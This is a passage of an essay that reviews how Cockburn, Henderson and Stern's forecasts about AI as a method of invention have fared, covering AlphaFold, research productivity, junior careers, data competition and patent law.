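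These findings are compatible, because a thousand papers may each introduce a new phrase and still be about the same few well-documented problems. Cockburn and colleagues expected a method of invention to lead to more ideas or different kinds of ideas, but did not consider that it might draw researchers toward the questions it handles best.

### What AlphaFold changed

Studying one tool can come closer to establishing cause and effect than comparing millions of papers. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein, which researchers previously had to work out through slow experiments. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern had this kind of tool in mind, a deep network trained on data from one field to make predictions about that field.

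Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after AlphaFold, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that already had one. Scientists were moving toward proteins they had previously neglected, the opposite of the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found in science overall. This is good evidence of a change in the direction of research, a greater effect than that of Atomwise, whose predictions mainly reduced the number of laboratory tests needed.

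Hill and Stein also found that researchers kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate, apparently using the predictions as an aid. They found no sign so far that early-stage drug development had shifted toward the newly accessible proteins. This could be a delay like the slow spread of hybrid corn, or a missing structure may never have been the main obstacle to making drugs for these proteins.

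### Productivity and a discredited experiment

In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research behind a paper that had seemed, for a few months, to give experimental proof that AI raises the productivity of research. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by the MIT doctoral student Aidan Toner-Rodgers, described the introduction of an AI tool at a large American materials laboratory. It claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, and that patents and new products followed. The European Commission study, completed in February 2025, still cites the 44 percent as a finding. Toner-Rodgers's paper should no longer count as evidence for or against the claim that AI makes research more productive.

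The remaining evidence is more modest and includes two studies covered in the Commission study's review of earlier work. Jeffrey Furman and Florenta Teodoridis found that Microsoft's Kinect, a gaming device with pattern-recognition software that turned out to be useful in laboratories, led to more, and more varied, research in computer science and electrical engineering. Christian Rammer and others used survey data on German companies and found that firms using AI introduced more new products and processes. The German result is an association, and innovative firms may be quicker to adopt AI. Neither study concerns generative AI, in which Baily and colleagues saw some traits of a method of invention.

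AI's effect on research productivity may vary too much for a single figure to be useful. *AI in Science*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, divides research into stages and describes AI as a better way to search possible combinations. The gains are larger in biology, where data are plentiful, than in physics, where progress may depend on rare anomalies. They are also larger for design tools such as AlphaFold than for tools that suggest questions. According to the paper, human judgment is indispensable where data are scarce or researchers must weigh competing aims.

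### Beyond prediction

Most of this evidence concerns prediction tools of the kind that Cockburn and colleagues described in 2017. AlphaFold and the neural networks in health research are still such tools, even though their predictions have improved. In the Commission study, Bianchini and colleagues list other uses of AI, in which software takes over part of the scientist's role in deciding what to do next. Some programs forecast research trends in quantum physics, which can suggest new topics, and others divide up the work among people studying mosquitoes.

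The large studies of papers hardly capture these uses. Scientists often report that a program analyzed their data, but they may not mention that a program suggested the idea or organized the work. Counts and novelty scores may therefore understate how far AI has moved beyond better prediction from large data sets, the mechanism that Cockburn and colleagues proposed.

### Symbolic methods

Later research partly supports Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's judgment that symbolic systems had stalled. Hötte and colleagues cite several studies arguing that AI research has narrowed toward deep learning at the expense of other approaches, including symbolic ones. But a symbolic program can still be valuable alongside a learning system. For example, mathematicians can write proofs in the computer language Lean, which is a symbolic system in Cockburn and colleagues' sense because a program checks every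 step against fixed logical rules.

The two approaches make up for each other's weaknesses. A learning system can produce a promising argument but may make a mistake partway through. A proof checker does not generate arguments, but it rejects any step that does not follow from the rules. Automatic checking becomes much more valuable when a model can produce proofs faster than specialists can read them.

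This does not revive the older hope that explicit rules alone would reproduce human reasoning, and Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's low expectations for that program still look reasonable. But they did not consider that progress in machine learning could give symbolic methods a new use. They also dropped papers that combined branches of AI from their counts, which would have made such a development hard to notice.

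## What did the authors expect for research work, data and competition, and what has happened?

Cockburn and colleagues ended their study by asking what would follow if deep learning were a general-purpose method of invention. They expected changes in who does research and how scientists explain things, and they worried that a few firms would control the data. They presented most of this as possibilities, not forecasts.

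### Spending on AI in place of skilled staff

Much research is a search in which every attempt uses skilled labor. Cockburn and colleagues expected deep learning to make each attempt much cheaper after a large initial investment. As an invented example, testing a molecule might take $500 of staff time, while a prediction system might cost $1 million to build and $1 per molecule to run. For a thousand molecules, staff would cost $500,000 and the system about $1 million. For ten thousand, staff would cost $5 million and the system still about $1 million. Organizations with large searches would therefore spend more on AI and less on highly skilled people.

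AI companies are a good place to look for this, because they can spend their research budgets on either people or computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two,

σ = % change in (compute / labor) ÷ % change in (wage / price of compute).

The higher σ is, the more readily companies replace researchers with computing power when researchers become relatively expensive; at zero, they need the two in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they measured computing power directly, but at about −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they measured it in experiments close to the scale of the leading models. The data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what researchers need computing power for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*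 (2026) describes this evidence as inconclusive. It suggests that companies randomly give some teams more staff and others more computing power, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the computing power.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* found that natural science teams that use AI are smaller. They average 1.99 junior members (people who have not yet led a project), compared with 2.89 in other teams. The number of established scientists differs much less, at 3.58 compared with 4.01. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern would have predicted this, but computational projects may need fewer people than laboratory work, whether or not AI replaced anyone. Most of the data also predate large language models.

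Newer evidence from economics points the other way. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, examined the acknowledgements of working papers, where economists thank the assistants who cleaned data and wrote code. In the series from universities, central banks and similar institutions, the share of papers crediting an assistant stayed between 27 and 32 percent from 2022 to 2026, while the share disclosing AI use rose from zero to about one in six. When Fourie compared papers by the same economist, those that disclosed AI use credited 0.55 more named assistants than those that did not. The average for papers without a disclosure was 0.83. The whole difference came from papers that used AI for tasks such as coding and data work, rather than only for writing.

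Fourie explains this with a simple model. If a project has scope x and each unit of scope takes e hours of an assistant's time, total hours are h = e·x. Better AI lowers e, but it also makes a wider study feasible, which raises x. If e falls from 10 hours to 6 and x rises from 10 units to 20, total hours rise from 100 to 120. Fourie can observe only names in acknowledgements, not hours or pay, so an assistant who used to work for a year and now works for a month still counts as one. Economists may also be more likely to disclose AI use on their larger projects.

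### Careers in research

Cockburn and colleagues worried more about the long run. Scientists train for years because it leads to a career. If AI replaces much of the skilled technical work in a field, fewer people may find the training worthwhile, and the authors feared this could "break science" in some fields. They also thought researchers might stop acquiring deep specialist knowledge if they could get results without it, leaving fewer people able to make breakthroughs.

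The best causal evidence on junior jobs comes from programming rather than science. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied companies that adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. After a year, adoption had reduced quarterly technical hiring by 29 percent in the group of companies for which they could estimate the effect. The reduction was concentrated in junior roles with a lot of coding, and departures did not increase. A career ladder might fail in this way, with existing staff keeping their jobs while fewer people get entry-level jobs. Studies disagree about whether this is happening across the economy. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites some that found falling employment or hiring among young workers in occupations exposed to AI in the United States and Sweden, and others that found no distinct fall in junior hiring after language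 models arrived.

Junior scientists who adopt AI seem to do well. Hao and colleagues estimate that they take 7.33 years to become project leaders, compared with 8.70 for those who don't. They are also somewhat more likely to become leaders at all, although the statistical support for this is weak. Ambitious or well-funded young scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, which could explain some of the difference. The comparison also can't show what happens to people who are never recruited because teams are smaller.

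Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's fear is easiest to recognize in mathematics, because AI systems began solving well-known open problems there in 2026. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT, surveyed graduate students and postdocs between 17 September and 8 October. They sent an online form to colleagues elsewhere, who passed it on through department mailing lists and group chats. The survey received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, and about 85 percent of the responses came from graduate students.

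Of those who answered the question, 69.9 percent said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the last couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports from the survey's charts that 9 percent had become more likely to continue, 76 percent expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job, and 77 percent felt less motivated to do research. One respondent feared that universities would choose AI usage costing a twentieth as much as a postdoc, which is the substitution that Cockburn and colleagues described.

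The survey is good evidence that many young mathematicians are worried, but poor evidence of how many will leave. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check and warn that their own views may have influenced the questions and their choice of groups to contact. People who were upset about AI were probably more likely to respond. The survey did not ask graduate students whether AI had made them think of quitting, though the headline of DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 70 percent of them have. On the question it did ask, someone whose chance of staying fell from 95 to 90 percent gave the same answer as someone who had nearly decided to go. Almost everyone responded before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, so the mood may have worsened since.

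The question about staying also did not mention AI, although the rest of the survey did, and young scientists have had other reasons to reconsider. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists for *Before the Exodus?* shortly after the US government began changing its science funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than had felt that way six months earlier. Funding probably explains less of the mathematicians' answers, since they were asked about a couple of months in 2026 when the main news in their field was AI.

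No field has yet clearly broken down in the way Cockburn, Henderson and Stern feared. Training takes years, so if fewer people entered a field, the number of experts would take a long time to fall. There is no good evidence yet on whether young researchers are acquiring less specialist knowledge.

### Prediction without explanation

Scientists usually try to explain a phenomenon with a few causes. A deep network can instead predict an outcome from thousands of inputs without identifying any cause a person could understand. Cockburn and colleagues thought relying on such predictions could have a drawback, because a general theory often lets scientists see why a small discovery matters.

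As an example, the authors imagined a network, trained on many x-ray images of molecules, that quickly and cheaply works out the double-helix structure of DNA. But the structure matters because of what it suggests about heredity. Each strand determines the other, so a cell can copy the molecule by separating the strands and building a new partner for each. The authors thought that noticing this would probably take a person with a much broader knowledge of biology.

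The first half of the example has largely come true. AlphaFold's database contains predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and biologists still have to work out what most of them mean. The second half is less certain, because a language model trained on the scientific literature has the broad background that a network trained on x-ray data lacks. Nobody can rerun the test with DNA itself, because any such model has been trained on textbooks that contain the answer.

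King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that AI can do more than predict. His main example is Adam, a robot scientist that his team built to study yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King and his colleagues had published Adam's results by 2009, eight years before Cockburn and colleagues wrote their draft. Adam worked in a narrow area, but it does not fit easily into their classification because it combined symbolic reasoning with robotics, the two branches of AI that they did not regard as methods of invention.

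King accepts part of their point. A prediction tool works on a problem that people have defined, and does not necessarily formulate explanations or decide what to ask next. He also thinks human scientists are still better than AI at identifying questions that are important, not merely tractable. The double helix example therefore still fairly describes prediction tools, but it no longer describes a limit of AI in general.

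In mathematics, the gap between result and understanding is different. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, according to DeepTech. A computer has checked every line, but mathematicians have not yet worked out the ideas behind it. Unlike a network's prediction, the result is certain and its reasoning can be inspected, but the proof is far too long to read. Brandenberger and colleagues asked young mathematicians whether they would still want the career if such "proof digestion" became their main creative task.

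### The race for data

Cockburn and colleagues expected competitive advantage to come from data. The basic algorithms were already public, but a neural network's performance depended on its training data, which a company could keep to itself. They thought private data could protect a leading firm even without a patent or the usual advantages of size.

Mitchell compared the technology to a hammer that needs nails and also makes them, with data as the nails. Google's search engine attracted users because it was good, and Mitchell pointed out that their searches then gave Google more data, which could strengthen its position. A rival with an equally good algorithm would start without that data.

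Cockburn and colleagues expected firms in each industry to race for this kind of lead, duplicating one another's work, and then to keep their data private. If five hospitals' records together would reveal a pattern that no single hospital's records could, keeping them separate slows research for everyone. It also prevents deep learning developers from learning lessons they could have applied in other industries.

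The argument depends on increasing returns to collecting data, which the authors presented only as a possibility. If returns diminish, a newcomer with a tenth of the leader's data may perform almost as well. The authors also acknowledged that competition was lively when they wrote, with more than twenty firms doing significant research on self-driving cars and none holding a decisive lead. They suspected that so many firms had entered in the hope of gaining market power later.

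Their patent figures show no sign of concentration. Every application sector scored below 400 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the highest score is what 27 owners with equal shares would produce. Some of the higher scores partly reflect small numbers of patents. Computer peripherals score 296, but the sector has only about 54 patents, so it would score roughly 185 even if every patent had a different owner. The figures are of little use in judging the authors' worry, however, because they end in 2014 and a firm can control valuable data without owning any patents.

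Besides networks for particular applications, companies now train general models on enormous collections of text and other material, a development the authors did not describe. Customers use the same model for law, programming or chemistry. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power as well as data, so it has a large fixed cost that a company can spread over many customers. This is a traditional economy of scale, and the authors had expected the data advantage to work independently of such economies.

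If private data gave the leading companies a lasting advantage in general models, others should find it hard to catch up. A useful test is how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a broad index of capability and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

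These figures may understate the gap because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. The gap is also larger on private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of eight to ten months on those tests, compared with four to six on public ones. Even ten months is short for an advantage that was expected to last.

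The authors were right that companies would keep their data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Competitors have evidently still managed to build similar models, perhaps because so much useful text is available to all of them.

*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed companies may still pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback, which would be a new version of Mitchell's hammer. The lag of general models is also a poor guide to specialized fields such as medical imaging or self-driving cars, where the important data are harder to obtain. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern expected the problem in those fields, and no comparable measure exists for them.

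### Sharing data

Cockburn and colleagues wanted governments and research institutions to encourage data sharing before private collections became entrenched. A scientist who shares data has to prepare it and may help a rival publish first, while most of the benefit goes to others. They therefore called for rules that give credit to everyone whose data contribute to a result, and for ways to replicate such results. They also asked whether a person's shopping and travel records should belong to that person or to the company that collects them, and whether consumers might gain if many companies could use anonymized versions of those records.

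AlphaFold supports Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's case for sharing data, because it learned from protein structures that biologists had placed in a public archive over several decades. If each laboratory or drug company had kept its structures private, nobody could have trained the system on all of them.

Mitchell agreed that access to data was critical but saw drawbacks in requiring companies to share it. A company that must give away its data has less reason to use AI. Sharing personal data would also give more companies access to it, so protecting privacy may mean accepting less competition. Mitchell advised regulators to concentrate on new areas with few competitors, because a firm that innovates first in such an area also collects the data for the next innovation.

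### Can an AI system be an inventor?

Cockburn and colleagues asked whether an AI system could count as an inventor under patent law. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this by applying in several countries for patents on a food container, naming his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor. So far, most patent offices and courts, including those in the United States and China, have refused on the grounds that an inventor must be a human being.

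The harder question is how much a person must contribute to count as an inventor when AI does much of the work. Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026), in *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, report that in 2024 the US patent office applied a test designed for joint inventors, which asks whether each person made a significant contribution. In November 2025 the office withdrew that guidance and said AI is a tool, comparable to the "services, ideas, and aid of others" that inventors have always been allowed to use. The European Patent Office also requires a human inventor but does not check whether the person named invented anything.

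Applicants in most countries do not have to disclose how they made an invention, so a company can name an employee as the inventor even if they did little more than give an AI system a task. If a competitor later proves this in court, the patent may be invalid. Shchetynin and colleagues found so little case law on this issue that they propose bringing test cases.

A patent requires an invention that would not be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, like Mitchell, saw that AI makes this standard hard to apply. If ordinary skill includes using a powerful model, many inventions that once deserved a patent might become obvious.

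### Innovation or imitation

How strong patents should be depends partly on whether AI helps innovation or imitation more. Mitchell suggested it might help imitation more. A patent lets an inventor charge high prices for a time to recover the cost of inventing. If AI reduces that cost from, say, $100 million to $20 million, a shorter or narrower patent is enough, and customers benefit from earlier competition. But if AI lets a rival copy the product for $1 million when copying used to cost $50 million, the inventor may never recover the original cost without stronger protection.

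Both can happen in the same industry. A drug company might use a neural network to find a new molecule, and its rival might use a similar network to find a slightly different molecule that has the same effect but falls outside the patent. Mitchell gives the older example of plastic molds, which made new designs possible and existing products easier to copy.

Contracts and technical controls can sometimes settle such conflicts without a change in the law. News sites can block aggregators from using their articles with a small file on their servers. Mitchell warned that this choice means little if one aggregator controls so much of the audience that a news site cannot survive without it. In that case the remedy is competition policy, not copyright. There is still no good measure of whether AI has reduced the cost of inventing more than the cost of copying, so the evidence does not yet support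 either stronger or weaker protection.
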